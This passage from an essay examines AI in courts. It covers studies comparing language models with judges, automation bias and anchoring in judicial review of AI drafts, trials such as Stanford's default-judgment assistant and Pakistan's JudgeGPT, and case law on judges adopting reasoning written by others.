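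A follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. In its case, a driver gives a friend a lift, they have an accident, and the injured passenger claims compensation. The court has to decide which jurisdiction's law applies. The researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to apply a fixed rule or a looser standard. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, as Posner said in an April 2026 lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

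There is a good case for preferring the model's behaviour, especially in a court that restrains the executive. The people who most need such a court are often unpopular. The alleged gang members in the Alien Enemies Act cases were entitled to notice regardless of whether a judge felt sorry for them. If sympathy decides cases, the government can win by choosing unsympathetic targets.

But a judge who follows rules strictly will sometimes reach a result that nobody who wrote the rules would have wanted. Suppose the law gives applicants 60 days to appeal, with no exceptions, and one applicant files late after spending 58 of those days in a coma. A strict judge dismisses her appeal, while a more flexible one looks for a way to hear it. Posner suspects that the models' strictness is partly a weakness, and he asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges. He points out that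 AI learns from the official reasons in published opinions, which may leave out what actually influenced the judge.

We can't tell from the experiments whether the judges' sympathy was wisdom or favouritism. A judge who bends a deadline for a woman in a coma might also bend it for a charming man who forgot. A departure from the rules isn't good judgment just because an experienced judge made it.

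*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) tested the tension between law and fairness much more widely. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments that produced about 50,000 decisions. The humans balanced law and justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking them for reasons or giving them precedents made little difference. Asking them to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people.

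This finding complicates the argument from quality. If one line of instructions can switch the basis of a model's decisions from law to justice, whoever writes that line makes for every applicant at once a choice that judges now make case by case. A legislature could debate the line in public and vote on it, which might be an improvement, but a court's software supplier should not be able to change it in an update.

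These models are all old now, and newer ones may balance law and fairness better. In the experiments, the models also worked from a short, tidy set of facts, whereas a benefits judge has to find the facts in a 300-page file.

### How good and how fair the models are

Models now do very well on legal questions with agreed answers. Martin and the legal scholar Daniel Ho reported in August 2026 that the best model scored nearly 89% on LegalBench, a widely used set of legal reasoning tasks. In a blinded study they describe, contract law professors preferred AI answers to those of fellow professors in about 75% of comparisons. The professors rated 3.5% of the AI answers harmful, compared with nearly 40% of one colleague's answers. The study is fairly close to the test Volokh imagined, although it used common hypotheticals rather than real disputes.

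Results are weaker when the answer depends on particular documents. On Vals AI's *CaseLaw v2*, a private set of questions about Canadian court cases, the best score in May 2026 was 79.31%. The models often found only some of the relevant passages and relied on general knowledge, even when told not to. If an applicant's case depends on one letter, a model could miss it and answer from general knowledge instead.

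Ho and Martin also found a fault that a lawyer could exploit. They had a model answer the questions judges had asked in a real appeal over TikTok, and many of its answers were impressive. But when a question misdescribed what an earlier case had decided, the model accepted the description and reasoned from it. A court would want to test for this by planting false precedents in the briefs, because a program could do well on hundreds of accurate files and still accept whatever the agency's lawyer claimed.

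Sentencing has no known correct answers, so *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used the average of the judges' own sentences as a benchmark. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did. This is better evidence of consistency than of accuracy, although the paper takes it to suggest that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges. Suppose four judges give the same offender 2, 4, 6 and 8 years, for an average of 5. The judges are 2 years away from that average on average, and a model that gives 6 years is only 1 year away. But if the right sentence was 3 years, the model is wrong by 3 years and the judges by an average of 2.5. Consistency still has real value to an offender who would otherwise have been sentenced by the judge who gives 8 years.

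Consistency can hide a shared bias, and the evidence on bias is mixed. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) gave five models pairs of cases that differed in one irrelevant detail and compared the results with earlier studies of people. In a discrimination case, people had made a prestigious company pay about three times as much as an ordinary one. Four of the models made it pay roughly one and a half to two times as much, and the fifth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the human figure. An expert witness's university influenced the models much less than it influenced people. But most of the models were more inclined than people to rate someone's character higher because she had been a victim, and none was less inclined.

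The models' answers also varied widely between runs, with Gemini's awards in the discrimination case ranging from $20 million to $325 million. Katz and Zamir found that models vary less than humans. The findings may differ because the tasks do, since a model that reliably picks the same winner can still give very different sums when asked for an award. Liu's study is small, with ten runs per question and some refusals to answer, so it is more useful for showing what courts should test for than for measuring how biased current models are.

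Volokh proposed testing an AI judge for racial bias by giving it the same case twice, changing only the defendant's race and making it forget the first version. Nobody can do that to a human judge, who would remember the case and guess the purpose. A court can therefore find some biases in software that it could only suspect in people, but this helps only if the court runs the tests and can get the supplier to fix the problems it finds.

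### What public acceptance can show

Better decisions may do little for a court's standing if people don't trust whoever makes them. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which laypeople saw human judges as fairer than AI judges, other things being equal. The gap had more to do with beliefs about accuracy and thorough consideration than with a judge's warmth. It shrank when the parties had a hearing before the AI and its decision was easier to interpret, and in some circumstances people saw the AI court as no less fair than the human one.

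People seem more comfortable with AI as an assistant. In a nationally representative survey in Kenya, respondents saw a judge's reliance on computer-generated legal research as no less legitimate than reliance on a human assistant's research. This supports step one on the scale, and perhaps step two, but it provides little evidence about whether people would accept a machine's recommendation, let alone its ruling.

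The Regulatory Review suggests that the preference for human decisions may fade, which could well happen as people get used to AI elsewhere. Volokh concedes that if the public rejects AI judges in the meantime, that may be reason enough not to have them, even if the rejection is irrational, because courts need people to accept their rulings.

People may see a decision process as more or less legitimate than the quality of its decisions warrants. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Huq recounts that the city returned to relying on human choices, under pressure from residents who distrusted the tool, and found far fewer defective pipes.

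People can also accept a bad process because they don't know how it works, as with the benefits court before the newspaper report. A survey of trust would be more informative if the court disclosed its software, but it still wouldn't settle the moral question. Most respondents will never have a case there, and a majority might be content with a fast, cheap system that treats people with rare illnesses badly.

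This problem gets worse when courts select software for its persuasiveness. As the software gets better at writing opinions that people accept, their acceptance becomes weaker evidence that the opinions are right.

### Accuracy without authority

A program that decided benefit appeals with almost no errors would still have no power over the agency unless a law gave it some, just as a retired judge with no jurisdiction has none. A sitting judge who makes more mistakes can order the agency to pay, and the agency must obey unless a higher court intervenes.

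A court should keep its authority even when a program is more accurate, though this might seem perverse. If accuracy alone conferred authority, anyone with a better program could disregard a court. The executive is likely to have some of the best programs, so it could reply to an unwelcome ruling that its model was right more often than the judge. The check would then disappear in exactly the cases where it was needed. People obey rulings they think mistaken partly so that the strongest party doesn't get to decide who was right.

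Volokh accepts that accuracy isn't enough. He thinks the US Constitution assumes that judges are human, since it requires them to take an oath and receive a salary, so AI judges would in most cases need a constitutional amendment with broad support. He also suggests that an all-human council could review the most controversial constitutional decisions. His argument is therefore best understood as a reason to give software authority in future, and it does not make a program's output a valid ruling now.

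Authority matters most in close cases, where two opposite opinions may be equally persuasive in the blind test. Posner said of such cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." More accurate software can't break the tie, because there may be no agreed answer to measure its accuracy against.

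## Whether judges who use AI still decide for themselves

People who hold the four positions disagree about whether a judge who uses AI still decides the case, whether reasons drafted by software can be her own, whether a court that relies on AI can stay independent, and whether lawmaking raises different problems from judging.

Whether judges who use AI still decide for themselves matters to every side of this debate. If judges approve whatever the software proposes, a court that uses AI to keep pace with the executive only approves things faster, and a judge who takes responsibility for a ruling is answering for a decision she didn't make. The human judgment that some people consider essential would also be lost. The question matters even to people who put quality first, because a judge who can't recognise a bad draft adds delay without improving accuracy.

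### What would count as evidence

Researchers can assess whether judges who use AI still decide for themselves by looking at whether they catch wrong AI advice, whether they have good reasons when they override it, and how much time they spend on each case. Asking judges is not enough, because a judge who reads an AI draft and agrees with it often can't tell whether she would have reached the same result alone.

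How often a judge overrides the software is easy to count, but it can be a misleading sign of whether the judge still decides independently. Suppose software gives three judges the same 100 draft rulings, 10 of which are wrong.

| Judge | Drafts changed | Wrong drafts corrected | Right drafts made wrong | Wrong rulings at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 8 | 12 | 14 |
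| C | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 |

Judge B changes the most drafts and is clearly deciding for herself, but the applicants would be better off with Judge A, who approves everything. Judge C reviews far better than either, yet she agrees with the software 92% of the time. A court can't know that C is reading carefully, and not just approving most drafts, unless it knows which drafts were wrong. That usually requires someone else to decide the same cases again very carefully.

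The time a judge spent on a case and the log of documents she opened are better evidence that she didn't think about the case than that she did.

It also matters why a judge follows bad advice. Telling judges to be careful is a reasonable response to automation bias, which more time or a stronger sense of duty might cure. But it may do little about anchoring, which can affect even a judge who checks everything.

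### What federal judges say they do

The best figures on judges' use of AI come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), which reports a December 2025 survey of 502 randomly chosen American judges, 112 of whom replied. Judge Rodriguez, who tested Merlin on his own trial record, is a co-author. Linna believes the survey is the first study of federal judges' AI use to draw a random sample, according to Northwestern University's *Federal judges report broad adoption of AI tools* (2026).

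LawSites reports that about 62% of the judges had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22% used one daily or weekly. The most common uses were legal research, at 30%, and document review, at 15.5%. Only 1.8%, or about two judges, used AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents that they file in cases. The same share said they used it to "make decisions", and 4.5% said they used it to "inform decisions".

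On these figures, most federal judges weren't asking AI for rulings at the end of 2025, so they could hardly have been rubber-stamping them. They mostly used it for searching and summarising, at the bottom of the five-step scale. That is reassuring, but a search that misses the best precedent can also change a result, and judges' use of AI may well have grown in the year since.

The survey relies on judges' own reports, and they may have played down uses that colleagues would disapprove of. The margin of error is about nine percentage points. Some answers are also inconsistent. When asked about particular tasks, 51% of judges said they didn't use AI in their work, although only 38% had said they never used any of the listed tools. One judge asked whether text prediction counted.

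Judges can also rely on AI without knowing it. Several weren't sure how their own staff used it, and about a quarter had no official policy for their chambers. One described a clerk who wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI system to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases the AI cited were fake. The clerk told the judge what she had done, but a clerk who handed in a corrected version of the AI's memo might not have mentioned the AI, and the judge would have assumed the clerk had chosen the issues.

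### Following and overriding risk scores

Judges have much longer experience with statistical scores that predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or reoffend. Like the benefits court's drafts, these scores lead to recommendations that a judge is free to reject.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the research and found that judges often overrode the recommendations of risk scores and that the scores had at most modest effects on decisions. They found no sign that judges were using the scores as a shortcut. In the first randomised trial in a working court, judges' decisions matched the recommendation 70% of the time, and access to the score made no significant difference to the rate of mistaken releases or detentions. In Virginia, which gave its judges risk scores for sentencing, the scores' influence shrank over time, though people who fear that judges will increasingly trust machines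 might have expected it to grow.

The 70% figure overstates how far the score influenced judges, because a judge who had never seen the score would often have made a decision that matched it.

The trial may also have understated how much judges would rely on a score that they saw in every case. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that only one judge took part, in Dane County, Wisconsin, and saw the score only in even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat all defendants alike might therefore ignore the score throughout, but might come to use it routinely if it appeared in every case. Raji and Liu model this possibility mathematically and don't show that the Wisconsin judge behaved this way, but it is a good reason not to generalise from one judge who saw the score in half the cases.

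In other places, risk scores did change judges' decisions. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) reports that after Travis County, Texas, began providing scores for 75% of defendants in 2013, judges released more people without requiring money and detained fewer before trial, as the county had intended. In a trial of risk scores in Polk County, Iowa, both lenient outcomes and very high bonds became more common. The effect seems to depend on the place and the policy around the score.

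Judges who override an algorithm are deciding for themselves, but the evidence is mixed on whether they do so for good reasons. One study in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review covered 62 judges and found that some did better than the algorithm. These judges were less willing to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The judges who did worse tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address predicts little about misconduct. In Virginia, judges were more lenient than the tool advised towards young defendants and harsher towards Black ones.

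Judges also rely on advice from people. A 1975 study in the same review found that judges setting bail said they considered many factors, but appeared to rely almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. Relying on the prosecutor weakens a check on the executive more than relying on a formula does, because the prosecutor is one of the parties.

The research on risk scores gives some support to those who think a responsible judge can use AI without surrendering the decision. However, draft rulings probably influence judges more than scores do. A score is one number, and a judge who has just met the defendant can easily set it aside. A six-page draft includes reasons, and a judge who agrees with it has finished the case, while one who disagrees has to write six pages herself.

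### Checking debt cases with an AI assistant

A trial at Stanford resembles the benefits court more closely, because the reviewers had to check an AI's recommendations against a file. The trial concerned default judgments, which courts grant when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. In debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6% of defendants respond. For the rest, the court's review is the only check on the company claiming the money.

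Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, first examined how well the human check works without AI. The court sends as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year to its staff. The researchers estimate that staff attorneys spend about four minutes on each case and must verify more than a dozen legal requirements in that time. They audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected first. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects serious enough to require rejection.

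A court can evidently come close to rubber-stamping even without AI. Four minutes isn't enough to read these files, which average 55 pages, and someone who doesn't have time to read a file will tend to approve it.

The researchers then built an assistant using GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. For each requirement, it searched the file for relevant passages, confirmed that the quotations appeared there, and then wrote a recommendation with links to them. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave the assistant to some of them at random. Each student had ten minutes to review each of 12 cases. If time ran out, the website marked the remaining requirements as satisfied.

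Students with the assistant were 6.0% (5.3 percentage points) more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. They gained most when they had to search many pages. Accuracy rose from 78% to 88% on the question of whether the company had proved the date of the last payment and sued in time.

To measure over-reliance, the researchers looked at the points the assistant got wrong and compared how often students with and without it got them right. Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they did slightly worse on these points than students without it, and this gap appeared across the requirements. The trial therefore found automation bias, but the benefit from following good advice was much larger.

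Averaged across the seven requirements, accuracy was about 88% for students alone, 93% for the assistant alone and 94% for students using it. Since the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes and still got about 6% of requirements wrong, they must also have rejected correct advice on at least two requirements in every hundred. They behaved like a mixture of Judge B and Judge C. Worledge and colleagues did not find the one-point advantage over the assistant alone to be statistically significant, and someone who puts quality first could reasonably ask whether it is worth a person's time. But the pattern is encouraging evidence that the students were deciding for themselves, because people who merely approved recommendations would have repeated the assistant's mistakes.

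The students worked in better conditions than the court's staff. They had a checklist and more than twice as long for each case, and they knew that researchers were studying their decisions. They used the assistant for only one session, and someone who has seen it get 200 cases right might stop opening the links. Worledge and colleagues recognise this risk and plan a year-long study with the court.

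The task was also unusually easy to check, because a payment date is either in the file or not. A benefits judge may have to decide whether an applicant is exaggerating her pain, and a link to a page can't settle that. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether judges would notice bad advice on questions of credibility or discretion.

### The trial in Pakistan's courts

The largest experiment with working judges took place in Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot that searches Pakistani rulings and statutes before it answers. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges from 118 district courts, about half the country's trial judges, to three groups. The first group of 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and a course on using it in judicial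 work. The second group of 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology. The remaining 182 took the general course without JudgeGPT.

Training greatly increased use. Judges who took the specific course sent an average of about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 for judges who had JudgeGPT but took only the general course.

The main result was an increase in resolved cases. The median district, where about a fifth of the judges had received JudgeGPT and the specific course, resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total. Appeals as a share of resolved cases fell by less than 1%, which could easily be chance.

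The estimate is less secure than the size of the experiment suggests, because Pakistan publishes court records by district and not by judge. Mehmood and colleagues therefore compared districts. The first 487 judges received the tool in March 2024, and the researchers tested whether districts with a larger share of these judges resolved more cases that year than in earlier years. The court records end before the judges without JudgeGPT started their course in 2025, so the 6.3% doesn't come from comparing the three groups. Each district's share also depended partly on how many of its judges had volunteered, and districts with many volunteers might have improved anyway. The researchers checked for earlier differences between the districts and found no significant ones.

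The size of the effect is also surprising. The average district has about 20 judges and resolves around 29,200 cases a year, or roughly 1,430 for each judge. If a fifth of them, or four judges, produced the whole increase, each resolved about 460 more cases, nearly a third more than average, in the nine months or so after they started. A chatbot might do that for judges with almost no support staff, but it is a lot to expect from a model of that age. The paper's summary table also lists a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges, without explaining how a share could be higher than 1. A calculation that uses the number of trained judges instead also finds an increase, but with more uncertainty. It seems reasonable to believe that JudgeGPT helped, but not to rely on the exact figure.

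Even a perfect estimate of how many cases were resolved would not show whether the judge or the AI decided them. Judge A, who approves everything, would resolve the most cases. Low appeal rates don't prove much either, since poor litigants may not appeal a bad ruling, and Mehmood and colleagues couldn't yet see how often higher courts reversed the decisions. Judges with JudgeGPT reported spending about as many hours on legal research as the others. If they resolved more cases in the same hours, they spent less time on each. That could be because they wasted less time typing and searching, or because they thought less about each case.

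The records of what judges typed into JudgeGPT are more revealing. Nearly 60% of prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal rule. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already decided the result and wanted help writing or editing the text. In another fifth, the judge handed over substantive work by asking JudgeGPT to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an opinion with little guidance. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?"

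Asking that question doesn't prove that the judge followed the answer, any more than asking a colleague would. But a fifth is a large share in a programme that taught responsible use to most of its participants. It also contrasts with the American survey, in which hardly anyone admitted to using AI to make decisions. The difference may be real, since Pakistani judges have far less help from staff. Logs also probably record uses that judges leave out of a survey.

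A text detector classified as AI-generated more of the later opinions by judges who had JudgeGPT, but this result is uncertain and comes from only 191 judges. The specific course moved judges towards using JudgeGPT to improve and summarise text and away from asking it open-ended legal questions, where false answers are harder to spot. The paper's introduction also says judges moved away from having JudgeGPT write whole texts, but the detailed results don't clearly show this.

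Mehmood and colleagues designed the trial to test whether AI could make courts more productive. They didn't give judges wrong advice to see who would catch it, or compare what the same judge decided with and without JudgeGPT. The tool also ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 family, which current models far surpass. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but judges might also check it less.

### When a draft comes first

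A judge who reads every page of a file may still be influenced by having seen the software's answer first. Research on human judges gives good reason to worry about this effect, known as anchoring. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments in which judges and jurors showed it, including one on irrelevant anchors in criminal sentencing. They also cite a study of real sentences that used mistakes in calculating the recommended range, and its results were consistent with judges being drawn towards the wrong recommendation. A judge who received a faulty AI draft would be in a similar position, although a range of months is a simpler anchor than six pages of argument.

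The same worry has caused a dispute in Los Angeles, where the Superior Court is testing a tool called Learned Hand on civil cases. About six judges can use it to condense hundreds of pages of filings and draft tentative rulings, which show the parties how a judge is inclined to decide. The tool can also learn from samples of a judge's writing. According to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings*, the pilot will cost just over $300,000 and run into early 2027. Judges must review and edit every draft before it becomes a tentative ruling.

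District Attorney Nathan Hochman objects that a draft which arrives before the judge has taken a position "greatly influences what the judge's position should be". An anonymous judge outside the pilot likewise said that the draft becomes a reference point even for a judge who rejects it. The court's spokesman, Rob Oftring Jr., replied that research attorneys and clerks have long helped with summaries, analysis and drafting without taking over the judge's role.

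Hochman's complaint covered drafts by clerks and judicial assistants as well as by AI, so anyone who accepts it should also worry about how courts worked before AI. But Oftring's reply shows only that courts have tolerated the influence of a clerk's draft, not that judges resist it. AI also makes it practical to produce a draft for every motion, including those for which a judge once had no draft and had to start from the papers.

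The requirement to edit does little to prevent anchoring, because a judge can rewrite half the sentences in a draft without reconsidering its conclusion. The tool's imitation of her style might make this worse, since an argument in her own voice may feel like something she already believes.

Tentative rulings at least let the parties respond before the decision becomes final, as they can to a magistrate's recommendation. But the parties may not know that software wrote the first draft. The court's chief executive, David Slayton, said state rules require judges to consider disclosing their use of generative AI, but don't compel them to disclose it.

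The court could use this pilot to measure how much the drafts influence its judges, much as the benefits court could by withholding some drafts. For a random half of the motions, judges could write down a provisional result before opening the draft, and the court could compare outcomes between the two halves. Six judges may handle too few motions for the court to detect a small effect, but it could detect a large one.

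### Safeguards for independent judgment

Writing down a provisional result first is also the most direct safeguard against anchoring, because the AI's answer can't influence a view the judge formed before seeing it. Quebec's checklist and Judge Dominguez Braswell's proposed software would both encourage this.

One experiment on risk scores gives some indirect support. Participants predicted whether defendants would offend again, then saw an algorithm's advice, and changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. People evidently stick to an answer once they have committed to it. We can't tell from this figure how many would have followed the advice if they had seen it first. Some of the advice they resisted was probably right, so a judge who decides first may stick to her own mistake even after seeing correct advice.

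The greater difficulty is time, because a judge who decides first has to read the file. If the benefits judge has 100 hours a month to sign 3,000 rulings, she has two minutes for each, so she could decide first in only a small sample of cases. The other applicants would go without this protection unless the court had more judges or fewer cases.

Citations to the record take less effort to check, because they let the judge go straight to the evidence. Worledge and colleagues chose citations because earlier experiments had found that fluent explanations can make people rely more on wrong advice, while links to evidence can make them rely on it less. Their trial is consistent with those findings but doesn't test them, because every student who had the assistant also had the citations.

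In an experiment, Nielsen and colleagues asked 206 law students to review legal complaints with a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting in the text, both, or neither. Highlighting cut review time by about 30% with no measured loss of quality. The summary made no difference, and students who had both were slower than those with highlighting alone. Highlighting also seems better for independence, because it directs the reader to passages in the document and leaves the conclusion to her. A court that wants faster judges could therefore start with tools that mark important passages before buying any that propose results.

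Citations and highlights show the judge what the software found but not what it missed. If the software overlooks the applicant's letter about her sister's earnings, the ruling may be wrong even if every link in the draft is accurate. In the Stanford trial, students caught only half of the defects in the chain of companies that had owned a debt, with or without the assistant, though there were only six such defects. A judge can reduce the risk by reading at least the losing party's main documents in full, whether or not the draft cites them.

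Training has been tested in a larger experiment than any other safeguard, but the evidence covers how judges used the tool, not how well they resisted it. In Pakistan, the specific course taught judges to verify sources and watch for invented cases. They turned to safer tasks, but they also used JudgeGPT far more. Nobody measured whether they caught more of its errors, so the course might have reduced the risk in each prompt while increasing the number of prompts. American judges appear willing to learn, since about three-quarters of those who remembered being offered AI training attended. But nearly half said their court administration had provided none.

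A court could measure a judge's vigilance directly by planting errors in a few drafts without telling the judge which ones. It would hold back those rulings until someone had removed the errors. Suppose the benefits court plants errors in 60 of its 3,000 drafts and the judge catches 45, or 75%. If the software also gets 4% of drafts wrong, there are about 120 real errors. If the judge catches these at the same rate, about 30 would reach applicants.

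The reliability of that estimate depends on which errors the court plants. A wrong date is much easier to notice than a missing letter, so a court that planted only wrong dates would get a result that was too favorable. The best errors to plant are ones the software has made in old cases.

Planted errors would also change how judges behave, perhaps too much. Raji and Liu expect people to follow a system less after seeing its mistakes, and cite research in which even a few bad warnings about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, could lead hospital staff to ignore the alerts. A judge who keeps finding planted errors might start rejecting good drafts, as Judge B does. To guard against this, the court should count how many correct drafts she changes and tell her afterwards which errors were planted.

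The test would be most useful if a poor result had consequences. If a judge caught only 20 of the 60 errors, the court could stop giving her drafts for a while or reduce her caseload. Reducing her caseload is probably better if she has only two minutes for each ruling, because she may know how to find the errors but not have time to open the files.

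## Whether reasons drafted by AI can be the judge's own

Even a judge who catches every error planted in her AI drafts signs reasons she didn't write. Courts have long accepted this when a clerk wrote the reasons, so the objection can't just be that the judge didn't write them. Whether it matters that software did depends on what a court's reasons are for.

### What reasons are for

In *Cormier v. Carty* (1980), the highest court of Massachusetts disapproved of a trial judge's adopting findings of fact that a party's lawyer had written. The court thought that judges decide better when they have to set out their reasoning as they go, that the parties need assurance that the judge fully considered their claims, and that an appeals court needs to know the basis of the decision. LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015) collects this ruling with many similar ones.

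A good AI draft is almost as useful to an appeal court as reasons the judge wrote. If the draft rejects a benefit claim because the applicant could still do desk work, her lawyer can challenge that ground whoever wrote it. She can also learn from the draft why she lost, but it gives her false assurance if the judge never considered her case. And the draft does little to make the judge test the decision. A judge who starts to write that an applicant can do desk work may look for the evidence, find only a form that the agency filled in, and change his mind, whereas software that he has told to reject the claim will usually finish the paragraph anyway.

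Reasons also constrain a judge in later cases. In "Giving Reasons" (1995), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports, so anyone who gives one commits to treating other cases it covers the same way. A judge who writes only "this claim fails" makes no commitment about other cases. If she adds that it fails because the applicant saw no doctor for a year, her reason also covers a later applicant who saw no doctor for a year because the nearest one was 200 miles away. She must then distinguish the second case or admit that her first reason was too broad.

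The judge in the benefits court signs 3,000 sets of reasons a month. If she only skims them, she takes on commitments she doesn't know about, and the software won't draft later rulings consistent with them unless someone gives it her earlier ones. The agency's lawyers, who see every ruling, could quote back to her the ones that help the agency.

Courts don't always give reasons, though. Schauer's *Thinking Like a Lawyer* notes that jurors are typically not allowed to explain their verdicts, and that American trial judges decide the vast majority of motions without stating reasons. In its 2006 term, the US Supreme Court received 8,922 requests for review and decided 73 cases with full opinions. A decision can evidently be legitimate without written reasons if people have other grounds for thinking that someone considered it, such as being able to watch the jurors listen in court.

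European human rights law requires judges to give reasons, but the standard is not very demanding. *The Judicial Duty to State Reasons in the Age of Automation?* (Hendrickx, 2024) traces the duty to the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Judges must at least answer the arguments that could change the result, but they don't have to answer every argument, and they may sometimes just endorse what a lower court wrote. If a convicted person attended the hearings and heard the essential arguments, even a judgment without explicit reasons may be acceptable. The duty is also formal, so the European standard doesn't test whether the reasons are correct. An AI draft that dealt with the applicant's letter about her sister's earnings would probably meet this standard.

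Because the minimum is so low, a judge who is short of time could write a sentence herself instead of having software produce six pages. For example, she could write, "I accept that these earnings were your sister's, but you appealed four months late." This is more useful to an applicant than a long draft the judge skimmed, and it would be hard to write without thinking about the case.

### Judgments copied from one side

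Long before AI, judges issued judgments containing other people's reasoning, and losing parties sometimes challenged those judgments on that ground. The Supreme Court of Canada considered an extreme example in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center et al* (2013). A boy had suffered brain damage at birth, and after a 30-day trial the judge held the hospital, a nurse and three doctors liable for about C$4 million. According to York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013), the judge copied 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs (87%) almost word for word from the family's closing submissions without saying so. He wrote 40 himself, and the other seven were a mixture.

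The provincial appeal court ordered a new trial, but the Supreme Court disagreed. It presumes that judges act with integrity and impartiality, so to overturn a judgment for copying, the losing side must show that a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would conclude that the judge did not put their mind to the issues and decide them independently. The hospital and doctors couldn't show this, because the judge had written some paragraphs himself, rejected some of the family's arguments and awarded different damages from those they asked for.

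The Supreme Court then found serious errors in the same judgment and dismissed the claims against four of the five defendants. A judge can therefore pass this test and still get much of the case wrong.

In the same month, England's Court of Appeal decided *Crinion v IG Markets*. The Crinions, a father and son, had lost a dispute with a trading firm over more than €2 million. The trial judge had written his judgment by editing the Word file of the firm's closing submissions, and the Crinions showed that 94% of it came from that file, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Electronic plagiarism?* (2013) recounts. The appeal judges called this thoroughly bad practice. Under their test, as summarised in New Law Journal's *IG Markets Ltd v Crinion and another* (2013), judges may use a lawyer's text, with acknowledgement, even for the reasoning that decides the case, but they must make clear that they fully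 considered the other side's submissions and applied their own judgment. The Crinions still lost because the court found just enough of the judge's own material to suggest that he had engaged with their defence.

The US Supreme Court had taken a similar view of findings of fact in *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), a job discrimination case. The trial judge decided for the woman suing, sent out a memorandum of the essential findings, and told her lawyer to write a fuller version. The city responded to that version at length, and the judge's final findings differed considerably from it. The Supreme Court saw no reason to doubt that the final findings were the judge's own considered conclusions. It added that even findings a judge adopts word for word are the court's own, and that an appeal court may reverse them only if they are clearly erroneous.

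Some American appeal courts are stricter about opinions, which explain a judge's decision, than about findings. In *Bright v. Westmoreland County* (2004), a federal appeal court refused to condone an opinion that was essentially a copy of the winning side's draft. It called judicial opinions "tangible proof" that the judge wrestled with the parties' arguments.

These tests would rarely catch an AI draft that a judge had adopted without thought. The Canadian judgment was saved by its fresh wording, some disagreement with each side and a different sum of money, all of which software routinely produces. An AI draft could also satisfy the English test on its face by summarising the loser's submissions fairly and then stating that the court had considered them carefully. Under *Anderson*, an appeal court might defer to findings of fact that nobody had actually made.

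Sir Stephen Sedley, one of the judges in *Crinion*, remarked that technology had made copying "seductively easy" to do and "embarrassingly easy" to demonstrate. AI makes it even easier for judges to sign reasoning that is not their own, but much harder for anyone to show that they did. The Crinions could compare two documents and count the matching words. An applicant who suspects that software wrote her ruling has nothing to compare it with unless the court kept the software's draft.

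An AI draft avoids the worst feature of these cases, because neither party wrote it. But fairness between the parties isn't the only concern. ABlawg (2012) compares *Cojocaru* with *University of Alberta v. Chang*, another copied judgment, and reports that the appeal court in *Chang* ordered a rehearing even though the case didn't raise the same issue of bias.

It also matters which parts the judge copied. Canadian courts consider how complex the case was, what the judge took, how much, and what role the copied material plays in the reasons, according to Mondaq's *Please don't copy this reasoning*. The same approach would suit reasons drafted by AI. Few applicants would have cause to complain if software wrote the paragraph setting out the legal definition of disability, but an applicant would have a stronger complaint if it wrote the paragraph explaining why the judge disbelieved her account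 of her pain.

Courts that use AI could follow the procedure in *Anderson*. The judge would write the essential findings, the software would expand them, both parties would comment, and the judge would revise the result. *Clifford v. Klein* (1983), from Maine, shows the danger of leaving out the first step. A judge asked the winning side's lawyer to write the findings without indicating why that side had won. The state's highest court set the judgment aside because the evidence was too extensive and complex for the lawyer to have guessed the judge's rationale. A judge who types "reject the appeal and write reasons" puts the software in that lawyer's position. Even excellent reasons would then be guesses about a rationale the judge may not have.

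### What a reasoned text proves

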